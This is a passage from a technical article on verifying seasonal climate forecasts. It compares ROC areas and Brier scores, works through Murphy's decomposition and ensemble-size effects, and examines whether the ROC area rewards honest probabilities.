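Yang and colleagues tested their formula on hindcasts from the ENSEMBLES project, in which five climate models each produced nine runs for start dates in February, May, August and November of every year from 1960 to 2005. The models came from the Met Office, Météo-France, ECMWF and institutes in Kiel and Bologna. The team examined forecasts one month ahead for three-month averages of surface air temperature, rainfall and the heights of two pressure levels in the upper air. They used the share of the nine runs in each category as its probability, and also tried combining all five models into one ensemble.

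For the height of the 200-hectopascal level in winter, grid points with higher correlations tended to have higher ROC areas, but the scatter was much too wide for a fixed relationship. This is probably because the record is short. It covers 46 years, with only about 15 above-normal winters and 31 others, so the ROC area of forecasts with no information has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The correlation also has sampling error, which may differ from the error in the ROC area.

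The team then pooled all the grid points along each circle of latitude between 60° south and 60° north, and the resulting points fell close to the predicted curves in all four seasons. The agreement was even better for surface air temperature. The ROC curves also had roughly the predicted shape. In the tropics, where the pooled correlations for the 200-hectopascal height were between 0.7 and 0.8, the ROC curves looked like the theoretical curve for a correlation of 0.8. In the middle latitudes, where the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, they lay near the theoretical curves for 0.2 and 0.5.

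Rainfall fitted the model less well. At high correlations, the ROC areas for the outer categories were lower than predicted. Rainfall totals are not normally distributed, because they cannot fall below zero and a few very wet seasons stretch the upper end. The fit improved visibly when the team transformed the totals to make them more nearly normal, which suggests that the shape of the distribution was a main cause of the discrepancy.

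Pooling makes this a somewhat less demanding test than the number of grid points suggests, because neighbouring places share the same weather and a circle of latitude contains far fewer independent cases than points. Still, the scatter shrank around the predicted curve in each of five separately built models. This is fairly good evidence that the formula describes real seasonal forecasts of temperature and pressure.

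Using the same data, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2018) had earlier looked for a link between the correlation and calibration in *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic and Deterministic Skills*, and found no good one. For a single model, the map of calibration errors for near-normal forecasts was mostly noise and did not resemble the map of correlations. A model with a high correlation in a region, and therefore a high ROC area, may or may not be well calibrated there.

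### Why near-normal forecasts score lower

With a correlation of 0.5, the ROC area is 0.73 for a warm season but only 0.56 for a near-normal one, even when the same perfect model supplies both forecasts. By the Met Office's rule of thumb, the first forecast is relatively good and the second is little better than guesswork.

The near-normal category lies between two cut-offs only 0.86 standard deviations apart, while the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.87. Even when the signal is exactly average, the noise puts most seasons outside the category. The probability of a near-normal season also barely changes with the signal. As u rises from 0 to 1, the probability of an above-normal season rises by 22 percentage points and that of a below-normal season falls by 17, so the probability of a near-normal season falls by only 5. Forecasts that vary so little can't separate events from non-events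 very well.

Simon Mason, Ferro and Landman developed this explanation further in *Forecasts of “normal”* (2020), building on earlier theory, including Kharin and Zwiers' companion paper on improving seasonal probabilities. They point out that the probability of near-normal conditions has an upper limit in a calibrated forecast. It is highest when the signal is exactly average, and it can exceed 40 per cent only if the correlation is above about 0.57. Many parts of the world have lower correlations. The probability of above-normal conditions, by contrast, approaches 100 per cent if the signal is strong enough.

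For any imperfect model, near normal is also the most likely of the three categories less than a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it is the most likely in about a quarter of seasons, even though over many seasons it occurs as often as each of the other two. When the correlation is positive, near normal is never the least likely category, so it ranks second in the remaining seasons.

Human forecasters do not always respect these limits. At Africa's regional climate outlook forums, where experts agree on seasonal forecasts, Mason and colleagues report that 70 to 80 per cent of forecasts gave the highest probability to normal conditions. Normal seasons occurred notably less often than the forecasts implied. Choosing the middle category produces badly calibrated forecasts, though it may feel safer than risking a forecast of drought before a flood.

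Mason and colleagues also give a formula for the ROC area when there are two equally likely categories, above and below average, and the forecaster says only which to expect. The area is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or 0.67 for a correlation of 0.5. If the forecaster issues the full range of probabilities instead, the area is 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2), or 0.73 for the same correlation. The correlation determines the ROC area only if the forecasts keep all the distinctions the signal allows.

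### How far real models are from perfect

In a perfect model, the ensemble average is as good at predicting the real season as it is at predicting one more run of the model. Climate scientists check this with the ratio of predictable components, or RPC:

RPC = (correlation of the ensemble average with observations) / (correlation of the ensemble average with a single run)

A perfect model has an RPC of 1. The model with half the proper noise would have an RPC of 0.66, because its runs are more predictable than the real climate. The model with half the proper signal has an RPC of 0.5/0.25, or 2, because the real climate is more predictable than its runs. Many researchers call this situation the signal-to-noise paradox.

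Several forecasting systems appear to be in this situation for the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the subtropical Atlantic that affects winter weather across Europe. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop on the evidence. In a comparison of seasonal forecasting systems, most but not all had an RPC above 1 for the winter oscillation. One study of recent decades estimated that the predicted signal was about half as strong as it should be.

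The ROC area does not penalize a model for having a signal at half strength. In the example above, such a model has the same area as a perfect model. Its forecasts would be much vaguer than the evidence warrants, and users could not detect this from a map of ROC areas.

The fault does matter to anyone who estimates potential predictability from the model itself. In this example the signal makes up only 6 per cent of the variance of the model's runs, compared with 25 per cent in the real climate. Under the perfect-model assumption, a signal of 6 per cent implies a ROC area of about 0.62 for warm seasons. The actual area would be 0.73, so the model would forecast the real climate better than the limit estimated from its own runs.

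However, the discrepancy varies by region and period. Weisheimer and colleagues note that it is smaller for a similar pressure pattern over the Pacific and North America, and that one study found no deficit for winters with strong westerly winds over the Atlantic. In hindcasts covering 110 years, parts of the North Atlantic had a ratio above 1 late in the twentieth century but not in its early or middle decades. A few extreme winters account for most of the effect. Proposed causes include links with the tropics that are too weak in the models, too little feedback from passing storms on the large-scale winds, and grids too coarse to represent either well. The participants did not agree on an explanation.

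Part of the difficulty is that the RPC is hard to measure. Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, considered a perfectly reliable ensemble of 100 runs with a true correlation of 0.2. They calculated that the RPC measured over 30 cases would exceed 1.5 about a third of the time by chance. With 300 cases, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time.

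The RPC differed between two sets of their own forecasts. In 100-run ensembles for 2001 to 2020, winter averages of the North Atlantic Oscillation over days 16 to 45 had an RPC of about 1.5, and sampling error did not seem to account for all of it. In a coarser ten-run version of the same model, covering 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023, the RPC for daily values was about 1 at every lead time. The two sets differ in resolution, ensemble size and period, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the difference.

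Small ensembles bias the RPC in the other direction. Roberts shows that the original formula, which uses the variance of the ensemble average, underestimates the RPC because leftover noise inflates that variance. For the model with half the proper signal, whose true RPC is 2, a nine-run ensemble would give 0.75 on average over a long record, and an analyst would conclude that the signal was too strong. Roberts recommends estimating the signal variance with a method that removes the leftover noise, and treating impossible results, such as a correlation above 1, as a warning that there are too few data.

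Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, use forecast scores to study the problem. They compare the skill a forecast would have if outcomes were drawn from its stated probabilities with the skill it could achieve after perfect recalibration. If the second is greater, the forecast contains more information than its probabilities convey. This version of the test also works for yes-or-no events, which the RPC can't handle. On artificial data, the test and the RPC identified the same forecasts as anomalous. The different measures gave no clear result on seasonal hindcasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation that earlier researchers had considered a clear example of the paradox.

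## The ROC area and the Brier score on the same forecasts

In the previous section, a warm bias, too little noise and too weak a signal each left the ROC area for warm seasons unchanged at 0.73. The models' Brier scores differ, because the Brier score depends on the stated probabilities as well as the information behind them. Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates these two influences.

### Murphy's decomposition

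Sort the occasions into groups by the stated probability. Group k contains the n_k occasions with the forecast f_k, and the event happened on a share o_k of them. The squared error is (1 − f_k)² when the event happens and f_k² when it doesn't, so the average for the group is

o_k(1 − f_k)² + (1 − o_k)f_k² = (f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

The first term on the right is the group's squared calibration error. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the forecaster had stated exactly o_k.

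Now average over the groups, giving each the weight w_k = n_k/N. The variance of all the outcomes is π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, and it equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

π(1 − π) = Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k) + Σ w_k(o_k − π)²

Solving this for the within-group part and substituting it gives

BS = Σ w_k(f_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − π)² + π(1 − π)

Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, or REL, RES and UNC. The first name is confusing, because REL is a penalty: it is zero for calibrated forecasts and grows as they get worse. UNC depends only on the base rate and equals the Brier score for always forecasting it. The skill score is therefore

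BSS = 1 − BS/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC

The Brier skill score is positive only if resolution exceeds the reliability error. This means the stated probabilities must typically be closer to the observed frequencies than those frequencies are to the base rate.

For Ruth, REL is 0, RES is 0.2² = 0.04 and UNC is 0.25, which gives her Brier score of 0.21. Karl has the same RES and UNC, but his probabilities are off by 0.25 in both groups, so his REL is 0.0625. This is more than his RES, so his skill score is negative.

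Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that REL and RES are also differences between Brier scores. REL is the amount by which recalibration would lower the Brier score. Recalibrating Karl's forecasts turns them into Ruth's and lowers the score from 0.2725 to 0.21, so his REL is 0.0625. RES is the difference between the score from always forecasting the base rate and the score of the recalibrated forecasts, here 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04.

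Estimating o_k requires enough forecasts in each group, which seasonal records rarely provide. Analysts usually put neighbouring probabilities into the same bin, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the two missing terms, which come from the variation within bins. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than average, the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25 per cent when there were few bins.

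The method of recalibration matters too. Siegert used 24-run forecasts of whether each European summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the one before. The Brier score was 0.139, against 0.241 for the base rate. The estimated reliability error was 0.022 with five bins but 0.010 with a smooth calibration curve. With only 27 summers, it is hard to say which is closer to the truth. (Newer decompositions remove the choice of bins.)

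### Ten forecasts of seasonal rainfall

In *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, Simon Mason (2012) made up three sets of forecasts for the same ten years. The event is rainfall above the median, which happens in five of the years.

| Years | Above-median rain? | Set I | Set II | Set III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 4–5 | no | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 6–8 | no | 20% | 40% | 40% |
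| 9–10 | yes | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Mason gives the Brier scores and skill scores. The decomposition and the ROC areas follow from the same table.

| | Set I | Set II | Set III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability error (REL) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Resolution (RES) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty (UNC) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Brier skill score | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
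| ROC area | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Sets I and II differ only in calibration. In both, three wet years and two dry ones follow the wetter half of the forecasts, but set I gives a probability of 80 per cent where the observed frequency is 60. Of the 25 pairs of a wet and a dry year, the wet year has the higher forecast in nine, the lower in four and the same forecast in twelve. Ties count as half, so the ROC area is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60, for both sets. The Brier skill score is below zero for set I and above zero for set II.

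Set III has the higher forecast before every wet year and the lower one before every dry year, so all 25 pairs are in the right order. But it is badly underconfident, because it rained more than the median every time the forecast was 60 per cent. This makes its reliability error four times that of set I. Its Brier score is still the best of the three because its gain in resolution is larger than the increase in reliability error.

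Mason points out that you can't tell from the rise in the skill score between set I and set III whether calibration or resolution improved. The improvement from I to II came from calibration, but calibration got much worse from II to III.

The Brier skill score can also be close to zero when discrimination is perfect. Suppose the forecaster of set III had said 51 and 49 per cent instead of 60 and 40. The ROC area would still be 1, but the Brier skill score would be 0.04, the same as for set II. A user who saw only the Brier scores could not tell that one of these forecasters had distinguished every wet year from every dry one.

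When resolution is small, a little overconfidence is enough to offset it. With the information in sets I and II, a forecaster who says 60 and 40 per cent has a skill score of 0.04. At 70 and 30 per cent the reliability error equals the resolution, so the skill score is zero, and more extreme probabilities make it negative. According to Mason, seasonal forecasts generally combine overconfidence with weak resolution, so their skill scores are often negative even when, as in set I, the event happens more often when the forecast probability is higher.

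### Five models with the same ROC area

The five models of the previous section, again with a correlation of 0.5 and warm seasons as the event, show the same effect with more realistic forecasts. Because all five rank the seasons in the same order, they have the same resolution, which is 0.034. The uncertainty is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. With a very large ensemble, the other figures are as follows:

| Forecasting model | Reliability error | Brier skill score | ROC area |
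|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Noise halved | 0.014 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Noise halved, cut-off taken from the model's own runs | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Half a standard deviation too warm | 0.039 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Signal halved, total variance correct | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The warm bias worsens the Brier score most and is the easiest fault to correct. Halving either the noise or the signal reduces the skill by about a third.

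Even the perfect model has a Brier skill score of 0.15, although its ROC skill score is 0.47. The two scales differ because the ROC skill score is roughly proportional to the correlation when the signal is weak, while the Brier skill score is roughly proportional to its square. For a perfect model with a correlation of 0.2, the ROC skill score is 0.19 and the Brier skill score is 0.02. With a correlation of 0.8, they are 0.77 and 0.43. So a Brier skill score of 0.1 for one region and a ROC skill score of 0.3 for another do not show that the second region has better forecasts.

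When the signal is weaker, a smaller calibration error is enough to reduce the Brier skill score to zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the score reaches zero when the typical (root-mean-square) error of the probabilities is 18 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, it reaches zero at 7 points.

### Resolution and discrimination

Resolution and the ROC area rise together in these examples, but only the ROC area depends on whether the event occurs more often after higher forecasts.

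If the forecasts of set III are reversed, so that 40 per cent precedes every wet year and 60 per cent every dry year, the ROC area falls from 1 to 0. RES remains 0.25, the largest value possible with this base rate, because the groups are the same. As JWGFVR explains, even wrong forecasts have resolution if they separate one type of outcome from another.

The Brier score gets worse when forecasts are reversed, because their reliability error grows, but it cannot always distinguish reversal from overconfidence. If we reverse set II, the event occurs 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 40 per cent, and 40 per cent of the time after a forecast of 60 per cent. REL is then 0.04, RES is 0.01 and the Brier score is 0.28, the same as for set I. But the ROC area is 0.60 for set I, where the event is more frequent after higher forecasts, and 0.40 for the reversed set, where it is less frequent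 after them.

Forecasts can also have substantial resolution and a ROC area of 0.5. Suppose a forecaster says 20, 50 and 80 per cent ten times each, and the event happens on two, eight and two of those occasions. The observed frequencies vary widely, so RES is 0.08 out of an uncertainty of 0.24. But the events are most common after the middle forecast, and there are as many wrongly ordered pairs as correctly ordered ones. Replacing the forecasts with the observed frequencies of 20, 80 and 20 per cent would raise the ROC area to 0.78. Resolution therefore measures what a user could learn from the forecasts if free to recalibrate them in any way, even one that changes their order. For this reason, Mason considers the resolution term on its own an unsatisfactory indication of skill, and finds it reasonable to require that the event become more frequent as its forecast probability rises.

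The ROC area and the resolution also differ in how the base rate affects them. When Ruth's dry days became ten times as numerous, with the same mix of forecasts, her ROC area stayed at 0.7, but her resolution fell from 0.04 to 0.005. Even as a share of the uncertainty, her resolution fell from 16 to 6 per cent.

### Better probabilities from the same ensemble

Kharin and Zwiers examined ways to improve the probabilities themselves in a companion study, *Improved Seasonal Probability Forecasts* (2003). One was to fit a normal (Gaussian) distribution to the model runs and take the share of it beyond the cut-off as the probability, instead of counting runs. If eight of 24 runs are warm, counting gives a probability of 33 per cent, but another 24 runs of the same model might easily have given 25 or 42. Fitting a distribution uses how far each run lies from the cut-off, which counting ignores.

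Tippett, Barnston and Robertson (2007), in *Estimation of Seasonal Precipitation Tercile-Based Categorical Probabilities from Ensembles*, report that in their simulations the Gaussian fit gave more accurate probabilities than counting. It also raised the Brier skill of the hindcasts, provided that the distribution had the same variance in every season. Letting the variance change with the spread of the runs gave worse results. The spread estimated from 24 runs is typically off by about 15 per cent, so using it adds error unless the true noise varies considerably.

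Tippett and colleagues calculated that, for a true probability of one third, the share counted from N runs has a variance of 0.222/N. With a normal distribution of known variance, the fitted probability has a variance of about 0.132/N, 40 per cent less. A fit to 24 runs is thus as accurate as a count of 40. With 24 runs, fitting reduces the typical error from about 10 percentage points to 7.

They then tested the methods on winter rainfall, which is harder to fit with a normal distribution. They drew small samples from 79 runs of a climate model covering the winters from 1950 to 2003, and compared each estimate with a count of 40 other runs. On average the Gaussian fit was still better than counting, and including the spread of the runs again didn't help. The fit did worse in a few dry regions, especially in Africa, though transforming the rainfall totals to make them more nearly normal reduced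 the problem.

When the variance is fixed, the probability of a warm season from the Gaussian fit ranks the seasons exactly as the ensemble average does. Counting ensemble members loses some of this ranking, so the Gaussian fit can improve discrimination a little as well as calibration.

Kharin and Zwiers also tried correcting the hindcasts statistically. The correction was moderately successful for 700-hectopascal temperature, which they used as the illustration in *On the ROC Score of Probability Forecasts*, but it did not improve the Brier skill scores for 500-hectopascal height, for which the raw forecasts were already fairly reliable.

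Murphy's decomposition helps explain the difference. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration, but cannot improve resolution in the same way. Recalibration can therefore improve the Brier score by no more than the reliability error, so it helps little where that error is small. A correction estimated from a short record also has its own errors, which can easily outweigh a small benefit.

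### The cost of a small ensemble

Counting a limited number of runs adds error to the Brier score even if the model is perfect. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, bring together several results on this. Let Q be the probability that the model would give with an unlimited number of runs. If the runs are independent, the expected Brier score with m runs is

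BS_m = BS_∞ + E[Q(1 − Q)]/m

The second term is the average sampling variance of the counted share. For a calibrated model, E[Q(1 − Q)] is equal to BS_∞, so the formula becomes

BS_m = (1 + 1/m) BS_∞

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the perfect model's Brier skill score from 0.15 to 0.12 with 24 runs and to 0.06 with nine. If the correlation is only 0.2, a perfect model needs at least 41 runs for its expected Brier skill score to be positive. The ROC area is less affected. If the correlation is 0.5 for an unlimited ensemble, ranking seasons by the average of nine runs lowers the ROC skill score from 0.47 to about 0.4.

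An ensemble of m runs with no information has an expected Brier skill score of −1/m, or −0.11 with nine runs, while its expected ROC area is 0.5. Ferro and colleagues show that almost all of this penalty falls on the reliability term if the record is long. The runs sometimes agree by chance, so the forecast may be 56 per cent one year and 11 per cent the next, although the event always has the same probability. This overconfidence comes from the ensemble's size, not the model's physics.

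Meteorologists disagree about how to allow for the effect of ensemble size on the Brier skill score. Müller and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the reference forecast should be a random ensemble of the same size, instead of the constant base rate. In the example with nine runs, the perfect model's skill score then returns to 0.15, because the same factor of 1 + 1/m applies to both Brier scores. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, suggest instead that a skilful forecast should beat the best unskilled one, which for the Brier score is a constant probability. The random reference makes sense for judging a model whose ensemble may later grow. But the stricter comparison with the base rate seems right for somebody who has to use the nine-run probabilities as issued, because that person could have used the base rate instead.

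### Misreadings of the Brier score

The Brier score has the advantage of being strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. But it is easy to misread, as *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows with simulated medical predictions. Hoessly constructed realistic risks of osteoporosis and smoking from a US health survey in which 7 per cent of people had osteoporosis and 26 per cent smoked. Hoessly then simulated outcomes from these risks, so the true probabilities were known.

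Comparing Brier scores across populations is a common mistake. A model of smoking that gave everyone's true risk had a median Brier score of 0.168, while a model of osteoporosis that overstated every risk by 10 percentage points scored 0.064. The worse model had the lower score because osteoporosis is rare.

Comparing Brier scores between populations can also mislead when the base rates are equal. In another pair of simulations, the event happened half the time in both populations. Perfect predictions had a Brier score of 0.200 where most people's risks were near 50 per cent, while predictions with random errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 where the risks were spread evenly between zero and one. Outcomes are harder to predict when most risks are near 50 per cent. The same problem affects comparisons of seasonal forecasts between regions with different potential predictability.

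A low Brier score doesn't demonstrate good calibration. The faulty osteoporosis model scored 0.064, which sounds excellent, but it implied that 17 per cent of people had the disease instead of 7. The skill score gives a better idea of how poor the model is, because it compares the model's Brier score with that of always predicting 7 per cent, which is about 0.065.

A model can still be useful when its score is close to that of the base rate. The perfect smoking model scored only 0.026 better than the base rate, a skill score of about 0.13, but nobody could have improved on it using the same information. By chance, perfect predictions can even score worse than the observed base rate. With 300 people, this happened in 2 to 6 per cent of the simulations, depending on the distribution of risks. It should happen more often in seasonal records, which are much shorter and often have weak signals.

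A Brier score of zero requires every prediction to be 0 or 100 per cent and every one to be right. If the true risks lie in between, even a perfect model scores above zero, though people tend to assume otherwise. A score of zero then suggests an error in the analysis, such as a model that has memorised its data.

The squared error treats overstatement and understatement alike, which may not match a user's priorities. If the true risk is 10 per cent, a prediction of zero has a better expected Brier score (0.100) than a prediction of 25 per cent (0.1125), but many patients would rather be told 25 per cent than no risk.

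## Does the ROC area reward honest probabilities?

Forecasters who know how they will be scored may have a reason to hedge, which is meteorologists' term for stating something other than what they believe. Somebody who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain might say zero if that gave a better score on average. A score is proper if forecasters can never expect to gain by hedging, and strictly proper if they always expect to lose by it. Under a score that is proper but not strictly proper, some false forecasts can be expected to score as well as the honest one.

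*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) classifies 32 measures by whether they are proper, and calls the ROC area "semi-proper", meaning proper but not strictly proper. This is correct if the events are independent of one another, but if they are not, a forecaster can sometimes improve their expected score by misreporting their probabilities.

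### The Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, but states f. By the same algebra as in Murphy's decomposition, the expected squared error is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on f, and (f − q)² is zero only when f = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With many forecasts, the score averages these errors, so the forecaster does best by making each forecast honestly.

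However, Hoessly points out that misstating a probability by 10 percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01. By comparison, if the true probability rises from 10 to 20 per cent, even an honest forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward hedging. Jolliffe and Stephenson give the example of the mean absolute error, which uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Its expected value is q + f(1 − 2q), where q is the probability of the event and f is the forecast. For a 30 per cent chance of rain, the honest forecast has an expected error of 0.42, but a forecast of zero has an expected error of 0.30. Forecasters can always minimise their expected error under this score by rounding to 0 or 100 per cent.

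### Scoring a whole set of forecasts

A single forecast has a squared error but no ROC area, because the area compares forecasts before events with forecasts before non-events. Whether a forecast of 40 per cent raises or lowers the area depends on the forecaster's other forecasts and their outcomes. The definition of a proper score therefore has to apply to the whole set of forecasts.

Simon Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, sets up the problem as follows. The forecaster has beliefs about the outcomes of n occasions, including how they are likely to go together, and submits all n forecasts before learning any outcome. The question is which forecasts give the largest expected ROC area. (If the event happens on every occasion or on none, there are no pairs to compare, and Byrne sets the area to ½.)

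The earlier result that ranking by true probability gives the highest curve concerned long-run frequencies, so it doesn't settle whether the area rewards honest probabilities. The area computed from a sample has the same expected value as the long-run area if the occasions are independent draws from one population and both outcomes occur. Byrne considers the independence assumption reasonable for sampling but extremely unrealistic as a description of a forecaster's uncertainty. It would mean that someone who had seen 99 of the outcomes had learned nothing about the hundredth.

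### Independent events

If the events are independent, honesty is optimal even when their probabilities differ. Take two occasions, i and j, with true probabilities qᵢ and qⱼ. Ranking i above j adds 1/(n₁n₀) to the area if the event happens on i but not on j, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of events and non-events. Ranking j above i adds the same amount in the opposite case. The expected contributions are

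i above j: qᵢ(1 − qⱼ)K

j above i: qⱼ(1 − qᵢ)K

where K is the average of 1/(n₁n₀) when exactly one of the two occasions has the event. K is the same in both lines because swapping which of the two had the event leaves n₁ and n₀ unchanged, and independence ensures that the swap tells us nothing about the other occasions. The difference between the lines is K(qᵢ − qⱼ), so the occasion with the higher probability should rank first. Ranking by true probability achieves this for every pair at once.

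For example, let three independent events have probabilities of 70, 50 and 20 per cent. Honest forecasts have an expected area of 0.75, and swapping the first two reduces it to 0.65. But forecasts of 7, 5 and 2 per cent also have an expected area of 0.75, so honest forecasts are not the only ones that achieve the highest expected area.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that the ROC area is never strictly proper, whether or not the events are independent, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian cancer with an area of 0.91. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave the area unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10 per cent threshold often recommended for more extensive surgery.

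### Byrne's counterexample

Byrne used an example with four events to prove that the sample ROC area is not proper in general. To illustrate, suppose a storm will take one of three tracks across four districts, A to D. The forecaster knows the chance of each track and where it would bring rain.

| Rain falls in | Chance | ROC area, honest forecasts | ROC area, C ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8/16 | 1 | 1/2 |
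| C only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| D only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected area | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

The honest forecasts are 50 per cent for A and B, 44 per cent for C and 6 per cent for D. If the forecaster says 51 per cent for C instead, C moves to the top of the ranking and the expected area rises from 0.65 to 0.69.

This happens because each pair counts for less when there are more pairs. If it rains in A and B, two districts are wet and two are dry, which makes four wet-dry pairs worth a quarter each. If it rains only in C, there are three pairs worth a third each. Ranking C above A therefore gains a third with probability 7/16, or 7/48 on average, while ranking A above C gains a quarter with probability 8/16, or 6/48 on average. The lie gains the difference, 1/48. It gains the same amount by ranking C above B, so the total gain is 2/48.

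The earlier proof fails here because the events are dependent. Rain in A always comes with rain in B, so we can't move the rain from A to C without changing the other districts. The number of wet districts also varies, which allows the value of a pair to change.

The Brier skill score can have the same fault. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that it is not proper if its reference forecast is the base rate of the same sample, though the problem disappears as the record grows long. In the storm example, the forecasts with the best expected skill score are 43 per cent for A and B, 50 per cent for C and 7 per cent for D, so C again gets the highest probability. Their expected skill score is 0.060, compared with 0.043 for honest forecasts. Taking the base rate from other data would avoid this, because the score's denominator would no longer depend on the outcomes.

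Prati and Johari find a similar failure in nDCG, a measure of search results. It gives relevant items more credit the higher they appear in a list, then divides the total by the highest total possible, which depends on how many items turn out to be relevant. In an example with three items, a dishonest order has a higher expected score (0.831) than the honest one (0.775).

### When an honest ranking is safe

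Byrne gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees that ranking by true probability maximises the expected area. The first is that the forecaster knows the number of events in advance, since all pairs then have the same value. This condition held in a contest to predict which of 8,960 possible links in a social network existed, because entrants knew that exactly half did. It also holds for seasonal hindcasts with cut-offs taken from the years being scored, because a third of those years must be above normal.

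Independence of the events is also sufficient. But Simon Mason points out in *Understanding forecast verification statistics* (2008) that weather forecasts often violate this condition when a score combines forecasts for neighbouring places or successive times. On a seasonal forecast map, for example, many places may turn out warm together, and the number of warm places is unknown beforehand.

The remaining condition allows the events to depend on a shared influence, such as the strength of an El Niño. Honest ranking is still optimal if it would be the best ranking whatever the state of that influence. Suppose El Niño makes a warm season more likely in every district but never changes the order of the districts from most to least likely to be warm. If the districts are otherwise independent, the forecaster has no reason to hedge.

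Byrne's second example does not meet this last condition. A forecaster thinks two models are equally likely to be right. Both models cover 100 outcomes, ten of which have a certain feature.

| | Probability with the feature | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 95% | 90% |
| Average | 67.5% | 70% |

The honest forecasts rank the outcomes without the feature higher and have an expected area of 0.496, while the opposite ranking has an expected area of 0.504. Model B implies only about ten non-events, so there are far fewer pairs of an event and a non-event than under model A, and each pair counts nearly three times as much toward the area. This outweighs the smaller gap between the two probabilities under model B. A larger sample would not remove the opposite ranking's advantage, since the proportions would be the same with 100,000 outcomes.

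Byrne describes both examples as quite extreme and suggests that limiting the dependence between events might be enough to make the area proper. No such limit is known. Prati and Johari show that, without one, ranking by true probability is always optimal for two or three events, because every sample that contains both outcomes has the same number of pairs. They also show that for four or more events, some pattern of dependence rewards a false ranking, though the gain in their four-event example is only 1/132.

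Forecasters are unlikely to pursue gains of this size in practice. To obtain them, a forecaster must know in detail how the outcomes depend on one another, and an expected gain of 0.01 is much smaller than the sampling error of a seasonal record. The ROC area's failure to penalize false probabilities that are in the right order is a much more serious weakness, because exploiting it requires no knowledge of that dependence.

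There is also a simple way to make the measure proper, which is to leave out the division by n₁n₀. This gives the Mann–Whitney count U, the number of correctly ordered pairs. Every pair then has the same value, so only the chances of the two possible results matter:

P(event on i only) − P(event on j only) = qᵢ − qⱼ

This is true however the events depend on each other, because the probability that both happen can be added to each term on the left. In the storm example, the honest forecasts have an expected count of 2.44 and the dishonest ones 2.31. The count is still not strictly proper for probabilities, since it too depends only on their order. It is also harder to interpret than the ROC area, because it depends on how many events occur. Dividing it by a number chosen in advance would keep it proper, but forecasts with no information would no longer score 0.5.

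### Forecasts issued one at a time

We have assumed so far that the forecaster submits every forecast before seeing any outcome. Real forecasters usually learn what happened yesterday or last season before they issue the next forecast. Byrne shows that this lets them get a perfect ROC area without knowing anything about the weather.

A forecaster can guarantee a ROC area of 1, once both wet and dry days have occurred, by placing each new forecast above all past forecasts that preceded dry days and below all those that preceded wet ones. Suppose the first forecast is 50 per cent and the day is dry. The next two forecasts are 60 and 55 per cent, and it rains both days. The next forecast must then lie between 50 and 55 per cent. Whether that day turns out wet or dry, every wet day will still have a higher forecast than every dry day. Counting correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the total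 number of pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the count is also at its maximum.

The forecasts soon cluster around one value, and their Brier score is then close to that of a constant forecast. Rounding to whole percentages limits the trick, because the forecaster runs out of values. The trick also doesn't work with hindcasts from a fixed model, as long as nobody adjusts the model between seasons based on the results.

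### Proper scores and equitable scores

All uninformed forecasts have the same expected ROC area, 0.5, which is one attraction of the measure. Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score equitable if its expected value is the same for all constant forecasts and all forecasts chosen at random. The Brier score is not equitable. If the base rate is one third, always saying 33 per cent gives an expected score of 0.222, while always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25, although neither forecaster knows anything about individual occasions.

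They proved that a score can't be both proper and equitable if it is an average of separate losses, one for each forecast. Let S₁(f) be the loss from stating f when the event happens, and S₀(f) the loss when it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, the expected loss is

(1 − q)S₀(f) + qS₁(f)

If the score is proper, this is lowest at f = q, where its slope must be zero. Since q could be any probability, it follows that for every f

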